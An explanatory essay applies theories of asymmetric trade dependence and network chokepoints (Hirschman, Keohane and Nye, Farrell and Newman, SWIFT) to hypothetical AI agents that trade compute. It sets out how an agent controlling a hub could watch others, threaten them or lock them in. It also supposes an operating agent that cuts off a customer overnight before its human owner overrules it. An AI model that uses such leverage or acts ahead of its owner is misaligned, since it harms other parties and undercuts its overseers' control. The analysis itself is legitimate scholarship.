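# Weaponized interdependence and asymmetric dependence among AI agents

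## What does it mean for one AI agent to depend on another?

Dependence between two parties is asymmetric when one would lose much more than the other if they stopped dealing with each other. The party with less to lose can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the phrase *weaponized interdependence* for a version of this that works through networks. In their 2019 account, a state with authority over a hub (a point through which a large share of the exchanges between others must pass) can use it to watch those others or cut them off.

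Scholars developed the ideas of weaponized interdependence and asymmetric dependence to explain how states treat each other, but the same reasoning can be applied to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, such as buying, selling or messaging other agents. It needs computers, electricity and a way to pay for them to keep working. If another agent came to control these resources, the first would be in roughly the position of a small country that buys all its oil from one neighbour. No publicly known AI agent owns a hub that other agents depend on for these resources today, so the evidence has to come from states, firms and simulations.

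### The claim that commerce restrains conflict

The hopeful view of dependence is much older than the worried one. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748; English edition 2024), Montesquieu wrote that "the natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace." He reasoned that two nations that trade become dependent on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He limited the claim to nations. Among individuals, he thought, the commercial spirit puts a price on everything, including moral virtues. The economist Albert Hirschman showed in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) that a related belief, that commerce softens manners, was widely accepted for most of the eighteenth century. The historian William Robertson repeated Montesquieu on this point almost word for word.

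A century after Montesquieu, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill went further in *The Principles of Political Economy*: "It is commerce which is rapidly rendering war obsolete." Mill's mechanism, unlike Montesquieu's, works inside each country, where trade multiplies the number of people whose personal interests a war would damage. Trade also leads a patriot who once wished every other country weak and poor to see their wealth as a source of his own country's. The forecast failed badly, since two world wars followed, but the tendency Mill described could still be real and have been outweighed by stronger ones.

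*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) retells a story about a leaky boat that the British writer Norman Angell used in 1914 to illustrate the argument. One man rows and the other bails, and if either stops, both drown. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, but the bailer answers that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that the more two parties depend on each other, the less useful force is to either of them.

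If the rower can swim to shore and the bailer cannot swim, they still need each other to keep the boat afloat, and they still do the same work. But the rower's threat is now believable, and the bailer will probably bail harder. The peaceful conclusion no longer follows, because it requires that A depend on B about as much as B depends on A. Hirschman had identified this premise in his earlier book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Liberal scholars have continued to defend something close to it, and Farrell and Newman describe their view that global networks make dependence mostly reciprocal. Measuring whether the premise holds in a given case requires a more exact definition of dependence than a large volume of trade.

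### Outside option and exposure

The volume of trade is a poor measure of dependence. In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2012) compare a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewelry and perfume of the same value. Losing the oil would do far more harm than losing the luxuries. Keohane and Nye call a relation interdependent only if its effects are costly to both sides, and they call other relations "interconnectedness".

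Dependence is about what each party would do without the other. Economists call this next-best alternative the party's outside option. *The importance of options outside of the game*, from the textbook publisher CORE Econ, defines it as the payoff a player receives by staying out of the interaction.

A house sale from *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates this. Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they are equally impatient, they will probably split the £20,000 difference evenly and settle on £60,000. Suppose Aruna has a firm offer of £58,000 from somebody else, while Mohan has no other house in view. If the deal collapses, Aruna sells to the other buyer for £2,000 less, while Mohan loses the £10,000 he would have gained by buying at £60,000.

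Those two sums are their exposures. A party's exposure is what it would lose by falling back on its outside option:

exposure = value of the present relation − value of the outside option

Aruna's exposure is £2,000 and Mohan's is £10,000, although the £60,000 price looks like an even split. This difference may give Aruna leverage, the ability to obtain concessions by threatening to end or worsen a relation. Exposure also gives both of them a reason to avoid a quarrel, though Aruna's is weaker. Holding back to avoid one's own loss is called restraint. Leverage and restraint both depend on what each party would lose from a break, which is why people can disagree about whether the same trading relation is safe.

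The definition applies to more than trade. Hirschman had written that a country's gain from trade is another expression for the impoverishment it would suffer if trade stopped. Baldwin pointed out that this argument still holds if one replaces "trade" with "interaction." On this reading, dependence is the opportunity cost of ending any kind of relation.

One party can depend on another even when their relationship is miserable. In an earlier essay, Keohane and Nye had objected to defining interdependence by mutual benefit, because two rivals in an arms race might both be glad to have nothing more to do with each other. Baldwin replied that either rival could stop racing at any time but continues because the alternative looks worse. The disagreement is largely about the word "benefit," since both sides consider the harm that ending a relationship would do. An AI agent that pays ruinous prices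 for its servers still depends on the seller if every other offer is worse.

The other consequence is that an agent can depend on a good without depending on any particular supplier. Baldwin notes that a country which grows richer through trade comes to depend on trade, though not necessarily on any one partner. Similarly, an AI agent cannot run without servers, but its dependence on any one seller of server time may be close to zero if ten others offer the same thing at the same price and moving is easy.

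### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Moving is often difficult and takes time, so Keohane and Nye distinguish two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before the affected party changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that party still faces after changing them, including the burden of adjusting. In their example, two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum seem equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has no such alternative, the second is much more vulnerable. For the same reason, they thought it meant little that the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, unless one knew how much time and money substitutes would take.

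The distinction carries over directly to an AI agent that rents its servers from a cloud provider. Imagine one that runs an online shop and earns $100 an hour:

- **The provider fails for an hour.** The agent loses $100 and carries on. That loss is a matter of its sensitivity.
- **The provider drops the agent for good.** The loss runs at $100 an hour until the shop is working somewhere else. If the agent's owner has kept copies of the model and the records, and another provider has room, the move might take two days and the new servers might cost $5 an hour more. The agent's vulnerability is then the $4,800 lost during the move, plus whatever the move itself costs, plus $5 an hour from then on.

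If only the old provider offered the model that the agent in the second case runs on, an hour's failure would still cost $100, but a permanent break would end the business. Someone who saw only the short outage could not tell the two agents apart.

Exposure, as defined above, corresponds to vulnerability, because an agent that falls back on its outside option has to live with it. Bargaining theory also has a concept that fits the short outage. Muthoo calls what a party receives while a disagreement lasts its *inside* option, such as the use Aruna gets from living in her house while she and Mohan argue over the price. The shop agent's inside option is whatever it can still do while the servers are down.

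Keohane and Nye argue that vulnerability is a better guide to power than sensitivity, and they give the example of Soviet purchases of American grain between 1972 and 1975. Prices in the United States rose dramatically, so the American economy was highly sensitive to Soviet decisions. But the American government had tolerable alternatives to selling, such as storing the grain or giving more food aid. The main Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The United States was therefore less vulnerable, and the stronger party, despite the rise in prices.

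Sensitivity still matters when there is no time to adjust, and Keohane and Nye allow for this when changing policy quickly would be too costly. For software, even a short delay in adjusting may matter. If the shop agent will lose a contract unless it completes a large order within the hour, an hour without servers does lasting damage, and a provider that knows about the deadline can exploit it.

Even a careful measure of vulnerability gives only what Keohane and Nye call a first approximation of who holds the advantage. The weaker side may care more about the issue and be more willing to suffer, as the United States found in North Vietnam, or the stronger side may be divided. A difference in exposure describes the parties' starting positions in bargaining, and a good deal can change as they bargain.

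### What an AI agent needs

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, is the most obvious need. Agents typically run on rented compute, either directly or through a developer who charges for each use of a model. The price usually includes electricity, which the data centre's operator buys, so an electricity company's failure may stop an agent that has never dealt with it.

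An agent also needs a way to pay, but here the party best placed to take that away is often the agent's own principal, the person or firm it acts for. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, predicts that principals will trust agents only up to a point and will not want to give them unlimited access to bank accounts and digital wallets.

Meeting one of these needs does not make up for lacking another. An agent with plenty of money still cannot run without compute, and it will lose its compute if it has no way to pay the next bill. A supplier of any one of them can therefore have power over the agent, even if the agent has plenty of the others.

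### Owning, operating and advising

An AI agent depends on *another agent* in this serious sense only if the other agent controls something like a data centre, a power supply or a payment system. This control can take several quite different forms.

An agent that owns a data centre would hold the legal title, keep the revenue and decide whom to serve. An agent that operates one for a human owner might set prices and cut off customers day to day, but the owner takes the revenue and can overrule or replace the agent. If an agent only advises the owner, a person makes these decisions.

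The differences matter because they determine who loses when the relationship is cut off. When an operating agent drops a customer, its human owner loses the revenue. That prospect restrains the agent only if the owner is paying attention or has written the loss into the agent's instructions. The owner can also overrule the agent, but may do so too late. If the agent shuts off a customer's servers at three in the morning and the owner reverses the decision at nine, a customer with high sensitivity may already have suffered most of the harm.

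An adviser can also become an operator in practice, when an owner approves every recommendation without reading it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), which considers whether people might entrust property to AI systems, raises a similar worry about ownership, that the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice.

In late 2026, ownership by AI agents remains hypothetical, in large part because of the law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own or transfer assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats AI agents as property themselves, each with an owner or controller who is ultimately responsible for it. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act, a British statute that received royal assent in December 2025, confirmed for England and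 Wales that a thing can be property without fitting either of the two traditional legal categories. The Act widens the range of things people can own but does not give AI agents the ability to own them.

Some proposals would change this. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reported in July on a Delaware plan for an officially supervised test scheme in which an AI agent would have its own legal entity, able to sign contracts, own property and be sued. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps," companies through which AI agents could use property. Humans would own the A-corps, so the agents would still be closer to operators than to owners.

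Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a difficulty for any such scheme in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once. Zucca's concern is who pays for the harm, but sharing a model can also weaken an agent's outside options. An agent with five alternative suppliers has much less protection than it seems if all five run on one model and fail together.

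Software already operates parts of hubs, such as assigning jobs to servers and screening card payments for fraud, within rules that the owning company sets. An AI agent that runs a whole hub and is free to choose its customers and dictate terms still appears to be hypothetical. AI systems more ordinarily advise the people who run data centres or payment systems, since no law stops those people from asking an AI system what to do.

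Suppose one agent operates a data centre, and another runs its business there and provides much of the centre's revenue. Both would lose if the arrangement ended. The open question is when these losses restrain both agents, as Montesquieu expected of trading nations, and when they give one leverage over the other.

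## How does trade give one party power over the other?

Hirschman argued that a country gains power over its trading partners because it can stop trading with them. He wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) partly to explain how Nazi Germany had gained power over the smaller countries to its south-east while paying good prices for their crops. Chapter II sets out the theory using the same textbook economics that free traders used to argue that trade benefits everyone. Hirschman accepted that it usually does, and thought that a threat to stop trading was effective because the partner would lose those benefits.

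### The supply effect and the influence effect

A country that can import oil and rubber can field a stronger army than one limited to its own resources. Hirschman called this the supply effect of trade. A government that wants to strengthen this effect will import what its army needs, stockpile it, and buy from friendly neighbours or along sea routes that its navy controls.

The supply effect matters mainly in war, or when a government threatens war. The influence effect, as Hirschman called it, would remain even if war disappeared. Country B benefits from its trade with country A, so B will make concessions, such as a naval base, a lower tariff or a vote at a conference, to keep that trade. This works even if A doesn't need B's goods. In practice the two effects support each other, since a country that depends on A is unlikely to cut off A's supplies in wartime.

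If one AI agent sells compute to another, the same contract can have both a supply effect and an influence effect. The buyer can do more with the compute, which is the supply effect. The seller gains influence because the buyer would suffer if the seller stopped supplying it.

Hirschman traced the influence effect to a sovereign government's power to interrupt trade. If nobody could interrupt it, B would gain just as much from trading, but A would have nothing to threaten B with. His book therefore argued, according to *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), for limiting the power of states to control their own commercial policies.

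B can interrupt trade too, of course, so one has to work out both losses.

### Hub and User

Suppose an agent called Hub sells compute to an agent called User at a posted price of 30. The compute is worth 100 to User, so User gains 70. User would gain 40 by buying from its next-best supplier. If Hub lost User as a customer, it could sell the same compute to another buyer for 28.

| | Gets from this deal | Would get from its outside option | Exposure |
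|---|---|---|---|
| User | 100 − 30 = 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Hub | 30 | 28 | 2 |

Hub's running costs make no difference here, since it would pay them whichever customer it served.

Both agents gain from the deal, but User's exposure is fifteen times Hub's. Suppose Hub threatens to drop User unless User hands over its customer list. Handing over the list would reduce User's payoff by 10, to 60, but refusing would leave it with 40, so User does better by complying. User can also threaten to leave, but Hub would lose only 2. User may doubt that Hub would accept even that loss to carry out its threat, which could limit what Hub gets, but User still has much more to lose.

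### Why the gain from trade is also the dependence

User gains much more from the deal in the table than Hub does, although the table could be read as showing Hub exploiting User. Together the two agents get 100, and apart they would get 40 and 28, so the deal creates an extra 32. User keeps 30 of that, which is why it depends on Hub.

If Hub raised its price to 58, User would be left with 42 and would lose only 2 by leaving, while Hub would lose 30 if it had to fall back on the buyer who pays 28. Hub would now be the dependent one, even though the compute and the alternatives hadn't changed.

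Hirschman argued that a country's gain from trade also measures its dependence on trade, and he took the measure from earlier economics. Alfred Marshall, an English economist of an earlier generation, had defined the gain as the value of a country's imports minus the value of what it could have made for itself with the labour and capital that went into its exports. If trade stops, the country has to go back to making those other things, and it loses exactly that difference. So if User gains 30 by dealing with Hub, it also depends on Hub to the extent of 30.

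So a country that wants influence over its partners should offer them good terms. If it uses its market power to get the best possible prices, it will be richer, but its partners will have less to lose by leaving. A government has to choose, at least in part, between making money from a partner and keeping power over it.

The size of the gain also depends on the alternative. User would lose 30 because it can turn to another supplier, but would lose the full 70 if there were none. Hirschman likewise distinguished how hard it would be for the dependent country to do without the trade altogether from how hard it would be to replace the partner.

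### Doing without the trade

Hirschman thought three things make a trade hard to give up. One is the total gain from it, which is the 70 in User's case.

The length and pain of the adjustment also matter. Marshall's measure compares a country's position with trade to its position once it has adjusted to having none. The transition may be worse than that final position, because tobacco growers, for example, cannot become steelworkers in a season. Similarly, Keohane and Nye later counted the burden of adjusting as part of vulnerability. Suppose the figures for Hub and User are monthly, and User would earn nothing for half a month while it moved its work to the next supplier. In that first month it would get 20 instead of 40, and its exposure would be 50 instead of 30.

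Hirschman's last item was the vested interests that trade creates inside the dependent country. Suppose trade with A provides a small part of B's national income but nearly all the income of one province, whose growers sell only to A. Those growers will press their government to stay on good terms with A, probably harder than other citizens, who each have only a little at stake. A can then have more influence over B than B's total loss from ending the trade would suggest.

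The exposure formula treats each party as having a single set of interests, but an AI agent usually has a firm behind it, and groups within that firm can want different things. For example, an engineering team that has spent years learning one provider's tools may resist switching to another, even if the switch would save the firm money.

### Replacing the partner

Trade between a large country and a small one makes up a much larger share of the small country's total trade. By Hirschman's figures for 1938, Germany took 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria took only 1.1 percent of Germany's exports and supplied 1.5 percent of its imports. If this trade had stopped, Germany would have had to replace a small supplier and a small customer, but Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for more than half of its exports, and few countries could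 have taken that much.

Hirschman wanted to compare countries on this score, so he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. One takes each partner's percentage share, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

index = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

An agent that buys 80 percent of its compute from one supplier and 10 percent from each of two others scores √(6,400 + 100 + 100) = 81.2. If it split its purchases evenly among the three, it would score 57.7. Ten equal suppliers would give 31.6, and a single supplier would give 100, the highest possible score. Squaring the shares makes a large partner count for much more than several small ones. Bulgaria's exports in 1938 must have scored at least 59, because Germany alone took 59 percent of them. Competition authorities now measure how concentrated an industry is with a similar measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,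 which leaves out the square root.

The index is only a rough indicator of exposure. If User buys all its compute from Hub, it scores 100. If the next-best supplier then improved its offer, User might have 69 left if it lost Hub, instead of 40. Its exposure would fall from 30 to 1, but its score would still be 100 because it still buys everything from Hub. The index also doesn't reflect whether suppliers would all fail together.

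### How to make a partner dependent

Hirschman then asked what a government would do if it set out to get as much influence from trade as possible. His recommendations, which he compared with what Germany had actually done, come down to raising the partner's gain, making its adjustment harder and spoiling its alternatives:

- Trade with small countries, which will find it hard to replace a large partner.
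- Trade with poor countries. A loss of the same size hurts them more, and they have less to live on while they adjust.
- Prefer countries whose land and workers cannot easily turn to anything else. Farming countries often fit this description.
- Pay more than the market price. The partner gains more from the trade, and its producers get used to a price that nobody else will match.
- Buy goods that nobody else wants.
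- Sell goods that bring the buyer back, such as machines that need the maker's spare parts.
- Give influential people in the partner country a personal interest in the trade.

German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s seems to fit much of this list, though it owed much to Germany's own weakness. According to *L' europe du sud-est dans la politique economique du troisieme reich (1933-1939)* (1991), Germany wanted raw materials and farm products but could not pay for them in hard currency, so it offered industrial goods instead. Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria accepted, although the exchange rate overvalued the German mark. They had little choice, because the western European powers were not very interested in trading with them.

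The payments went through clearing accounts. A German firm that bought Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account in Berlin, and Bulgaria's central bank paid the Bulgarian exporter in local currency. Bulgaria could then spend the marks only on German goods, so each sale to Germany more or less committed it to a purchase from Germany. The arrangement also divided Bulgarian interests, because exporters got a high price in local currency while the country got marks that bought less than the official exchange rate implied.

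Germany also paid more than the world price for eastern European exports, which could make suppliers dependent on it. As an invented example, suppose the world price for a load of tobacco is 100 and Germany pays 130. Growers plant poorer land and hire more workers, until the last loads cost 120 to produce. They are better off, but if Germany stops buying, they will lose 20 on each of those loads by selling at the world price. Adapting to one buyer has made their outside option worse, which economists call lock-in. Tobacco was also a good choice for Germany because British smokers preferred Virginia leaf to the oriental tobacco that Bulgaria grew, so Bulgaria had fewer alternative buyers.

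Private individuals did much of the work of building these ties. Gross's *Export Empire* describes how German businessmen and academics used trade fairs, chambers of commerce, educational exchanges and development projects to make Germany the Balkan states' largest trading partner between 1918 and 1941. A local merchant who had learned the business from German firms and sold mostly their goods had reason to want good relations with Berlin. The vested interests Hirschman described could grow out of such contacts without government planning.

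Hub could treat User in much the same way, with offers that User might be delighted to accept. If Hub cut its price from 30 to 28, User's exposure would rise from 30 to 32. If Hub also gave User free tools that worked only on Hub's machines, User would find it increasingly hard to switch suppliers, and the 40 it could expect from the next supplier would begin to fall.

### How much did German policy achieve?

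*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* points out that Hirschman denied Germany needed to buy influence with high prices, though some readers took him to mean that it had simply done so. In his view, Germany began turning to its south-eastern neighbours before Hitler came to power and for economic reasons, because all of these countries, including Germany, had debts and weak currencies. He wrote that elements of power are "potentially inherent in such 'harmless' trade relations" as those between big and small countries or rich and poor ones. On this view, a country can gain leverage without trying to and discover it later.

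Later archival work suggests that Nazi trade policy alone did little to exploit the smaller European countries before the war. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) used records of Germany's secret foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and found that exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then massive. He also found that south-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and that the adjusted figures show a regional pattern similar to that of 1913.

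The finding about exploitation weakens Hirschman's theory less than it might seem to. Ritschl attributes the exploitation claim to Hirschman among others, but the influence effect doesn't require the stronger country to extract anything through prices. If anything, it works better when the weaker country benefits substantially from the trade. The comparison with 1913 is a bigger problem for the theory, because it suggests that the policies on Hirschman's list may have restored an old pattern of trade more than they created a new one. His basic claim still holds, since Bulgaria would have found Germany hard to replace whatever the origin of the trade, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that a government can create dependence at will.

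It is also much easier to show that these countries depended on Germany than to show that their dependence changed what they did. Hungary and Romania joined Germany's alliance in November 1940, and Bulgaria followed in March 1941. But Germany had already defeated France, and by March its troops were massed in Romania, on Bulgaria's northern border. A small country in that position might well have joined even if it had no trade with Germany. The German case illustrates Hirschman's mechanism well, but it is weak evidence of how strong the mechanism is. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that economists have only recently begun to test his predictions with modern trade data.

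### Hirschman's second thoughts

More than thirty years later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticized his own earlier analysis. He still thought he had described the lopsided relation correctly, but he faulted himself for not asking how the weaker country would react to it. He now wrote that calculations based only on the ability to inflict economic punishment were "bound to be inadequate guides" to how relations develop.

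The weaker country may care more, as Keohane and Nye acknowledged, and may accept hardship to gain its freedom. For example, Yugoslavia, which had accepted Germany's terms in the 1930s, joined the German alliance on 25 March 1941. Two days later a group of officers overthrew the government, to cheering crowds in Belgrade, and Germany invaded on 6 April. The officers' action makes little sense if one looks only at what Yugoslavia stood to lose. Similarly, User's exposure of 30 is what it would lose by becoming independent, so Hub's threat will fail if User's owner would accept a loss of more than 30 to stop taking orders from Hub.

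The two countries also give each other unequal attention. A dominant country has interests all over the world, while a dependent one can concentrate its best diplomats on one or a few partners. Bulgaria supplied only 1.5 percent of Germany's imports, so Germany could easily do without them, and few senior people in Berlin would have spent much time thinking about Bulgaria. Hirschman expected the dependent country to work harder to break free than the dominant country would work to keep it dependent, although this might not apply to an AI agent that could watch all its customers closely at once.

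The dependent country can also use its gains from trade to escape its dependence, by building its own industry or paying to enter new markets. Suppose User could pay 60 once to adapt its software to run well on the next supplier's machines, which would raise what it could make there from 40 a month to 65. User makes 70 a month from its deal with Hub, so one month's gains would cover the work. Its exposure would then fall from 30 to 5, even if it stayed with Hub. Hub could try to prevent this by making User promise not to adapt its software, and User might have to agree while its exposure was still 30. But Hub would have to notice the work before User finished it.

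## How does control of a hub give power over a whole network?

User could largely free itself from Hub by getting its software ready for one other supplier. But suppose every supplier takes payment through the same clearing service. If that service refused to handle User's payments, User would lose all its suppliers at once, and being ready to switch suppliers would not help. User may pay the service very little and rarely think about it, but it depends on the service because all its purchases go through it.

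Farrell and Newman built their 2019 theory on positions of this kind. In the relations that Hirschman described, a government can withhold only its own country's trade. A government with a very large home market can also demand concessions from foreign firms that want to sell there. In both cases, the target can look for other trading partners. A government that controls a hub can go further and interfere with trade between two other countries, even when its own firms take no part in that trade. *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, a later chapter by Farrell and Newman, contrasts older sanctions, which denied access to a domestic market, with newer ones that deny access to the networks that support the world economy.

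### Why networks form hubs

Hubs can form without anyone planning them. Network researchers call the parties in a network nodes, and a node's degree is the number of ties it has. As a network grows, newcomers tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties. Suppose a newcomer's chance of choosing a node is proportional to the node's degree. If agent A has six partners and agent B has two, the newcomer is three times as likely to choose A, and the gap between them will probably widen as more newcomers arrive, even if A gained its early lead by luck.

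Farrell and Newman also give more practical reasons why hubs form. Many services become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. A messaging system with two members is nearly worthless, but a bank can hardly refuse to join one that every other bank uses. Central arrangements are also cheaper to run. Connecting ten agents directly to one another takes 45 lines, but connecting them through a hub takes only ten. For 11,000 banks, direct connections would take about 60 million lines, compared with 11,000 through a hub. A central node also gathers more information because it deals with more partners, and others connect to it to get that information.

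A better hub may fail to replace one that everyone already uses. Suppose each of ten agents gains 1 for every other agent it can reach through the old hub, or 9 in all. A rival hub would give them 2 per partner. If all ten moved, each would get 18, but an agent that moves alone reaches nobody and gets nothing. An agent gains by moving only when at least four others have already moved, since it would then get 8 at the new hub and 5 at the old one. Farrell and Newman explain Facebook's survival in much the same way. Competitors offered more privacy, but few people wanted to move to a service their friends didn't use.

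The problem is less serious if agents can use both hubs at once, as many people use several messaging apps. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs resist change over the short to medium term, but they expect users to leave if the disadvantages of staying come to outweigh the benefits.

### Watching and excluding

Whoever controls a hub can learn about others from what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. The controller can also stop others from using the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. Britain had both powers before the First World War. It was the centre of the world's trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going. It also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, and planned to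 use this against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of the undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

The strength of each effect depends on the shape of the network. If ten AI agents all trade with one another, they form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2).

If ten agents can trade only through one clearing hub, the hub sees the trade between all 45 pairs and could stop all of it by refusing service. It would rarely want to go that far, but it could exclude a single agent. That agent would lose all nine of its trading partners, while each of the others would lose only one. The hub would give up its fees on nine pairs, and the other 36 would trade as before, so the rest of the network may not object very strongly.

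If the ten agents instead form a ring, each has a link to two neighbours and passes messages along for the others. When one agent drops out, all 36 pairs among the remaining nine stay connected because messages can go round the other way. The longest route grows from five steps to eight, though, and losing a second agent could split the network in two. An agent in the ring also sees much less than the clearing hub does. If messages take the shortest route, it relays them for at most ten of the 36 pairs it doesn't belong to.

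If two interchangeable hubs are each open to all ten agents and able to handle all their trade, neither can cut an agent off from trade on its own, because the agent can use the other. But each hub still sees whatever passes through it, so a second hub protects better against exclusion than against surveillance. It protects against neither if one company or government can give orders to both hubs.

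Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, points out that Farrell and Newman are mainly interested in nodes with high *betweenness centrality*, which measures how far a node acts as a broker between others. A node's score is the number of pairs whose shortest route runs through it, with a pair counting as half if an equally short route avoids the node. The clearing hub scores 45, and each agent in the ring scores 8. Degree, the number of ties a node has, can be misleading here, because an agent with ties to all nine others may still be unable to stop any of them from trading if they also have ties to each other.

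### Jurisdiction and institutions

A government can use a hub only if it can give orders to the people who run it, so Farrell and Newman's first condition is physical or legal jurisdiction. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to cooperate.

The other condition is that the government's institutions enable it to use the hub. It needs suitable laws, an agency that can enforce them, and the ability to overcome opposition at home. Privacy law in the European Union, for example, limits the data that internet companies may collect and store, so European governments have less data to examine. The EU has also lacked a counterpart to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that administers financial sanctions.

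Similarly, an AI agent that operated a hub for a human owner would have neither power if it had to follow rules that made it serve every paying customer and kept it from reading their records.

### SWIFT

When a bank pays a bank in another country, the money moves between accounts that banks hold with each other, and the banks send the payment instructions separately. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, carries the vast majority of these instructions. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) explain in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* that SWIFT does not hold or transfer the money. Before SWIFT, banks used telex, a network of teleprinters. Its messages had no standard format, and a single payment often took more than ten of them.

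Banks created SWIFT partly to avoid depending on someone else's hub. Citibank had developed its own messaging system and tried to impose it on the banks it dealt with, and European banks feared an American monopoly. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 1997, the European Commission had concluded that SWIFT was itself a monopoly. In 2020, more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it to send an average of 37.7 million messages a day.

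In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. It kept refusing until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US Treasury began to subpoena its data. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. According to Cipriani and colleagues, the early subpoenas covered every message sent within a certain period, including those of non-Americans. The public learned of the programme from newspapers in 2006.

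European governments objected, and SWIFT created a separate European processing zone, which most countries chose to join. Cipriani and colleagues write that American surveillance cannot reach traffic there. But Farrell and Newman write that EU leaders quietly accepted the programme as long as the United States shared what it found. The EU transferred financial messaging data to the United States under a formal agreement. In 2017 the European Commission still considered the programme important. The two accounts are compatible if American subpoenas could no longer reach the European data but the EU handed some of it over by agreement.

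Iran's exclusion from SWIFT began with a private campaign. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a group led by prominent American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT and accused Iran of using its system to finance a nuclear weapons programme. In its report for 2010, SWIFT had counted 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions among its users. On 2 February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU banned messaging services for the Iranian institutions on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. According to FDD (2015), a think tank that favours sanctions, Iran was the first country expelled from SWIFT.

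Iran made its return to SWIFT a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and SWIFT reconnected a number of Iranian banks in February 2016, after the deal. This is good evidence that the exclusion mattered to Iran, but weaker evidence that it produced the deal, because Iran was also under an oil embargo and many other sanctions.

A request to SWIFT was not enough without government backing. From 2004, human rights groups urged SWIFT to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers. SWIFT was as able to disconnect these banks as Iran's, but it refused because no EU law required it to.

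Farrell and Newman thought the United States might have struggled to exclude Iran from SWIFT in 2012 if the EU had firmly opposed it. Events in 2018 suggest it might have succeeded. The United States had left the nuclear agreement and was again threatening SWIFT with sanctions, and this time the EU resisted. SWIFT still disconnected certain Iranian banks that November. According to Euromoney's *Banking*, it called the step "regrettable" but in the interest of the global financial system's stability. SWIFT was still based in Belgium, so jurisdiction seems to include the ability to punish a hub's operators from abroad. In February 2022 the United States and Europe were on the same side again, and some Russian banks lost access to SWIFT.

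Exclusion can also make the target harder to watch. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* describes how financial sanctions pushed Iranian trade towards opaque intermediaries in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Once a bank stops sending its messages through the hub, nobody there can read them. A government that uses the chokepoint effect therefore gives up some of the panopticon effect.

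### The internet

The internet's cables and businesses became centralized, even though its engineers designed it to work more like the ring, so that messages could find another route if one failed. That design makes the internet look like a hard case for the theory, and in the 1990s many people, including President Bill Clinton, believed that governments could not really control it. But by Farrell and Newman's figures, about 300 cables carry 97 percent of the internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. A few American companies came to dominate search, social media and cloud computing, helped by network effects and by a 1996 US law that protected them from liability for what their users posted.

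All this let the United States monitor a great deal of communication. Under a programme called PRISM, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic surveillance, also copied traffic in bulk with the help of telecommunications companies such as AT&T, and collected more data where undersea cables come ashore. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said, "This is a home game for us." Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed much of this in 2013. The United States then introduced reforms that put some limits on access to Americans' data, and it gave assurances to allies.

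The United States did much less to exclude anyone, at least up to 2019, when Farrell and Newman published their account. It exempted some technology from its sanctions on Iran so Iranians could communicate more freely. Farrell and Newman give two reasons for this restraint. The government had committed itself to leaving online business alone, so it had few legal means of ordering companies to cut people off. It also believed an open internet was good for American companies and democracy abroad.

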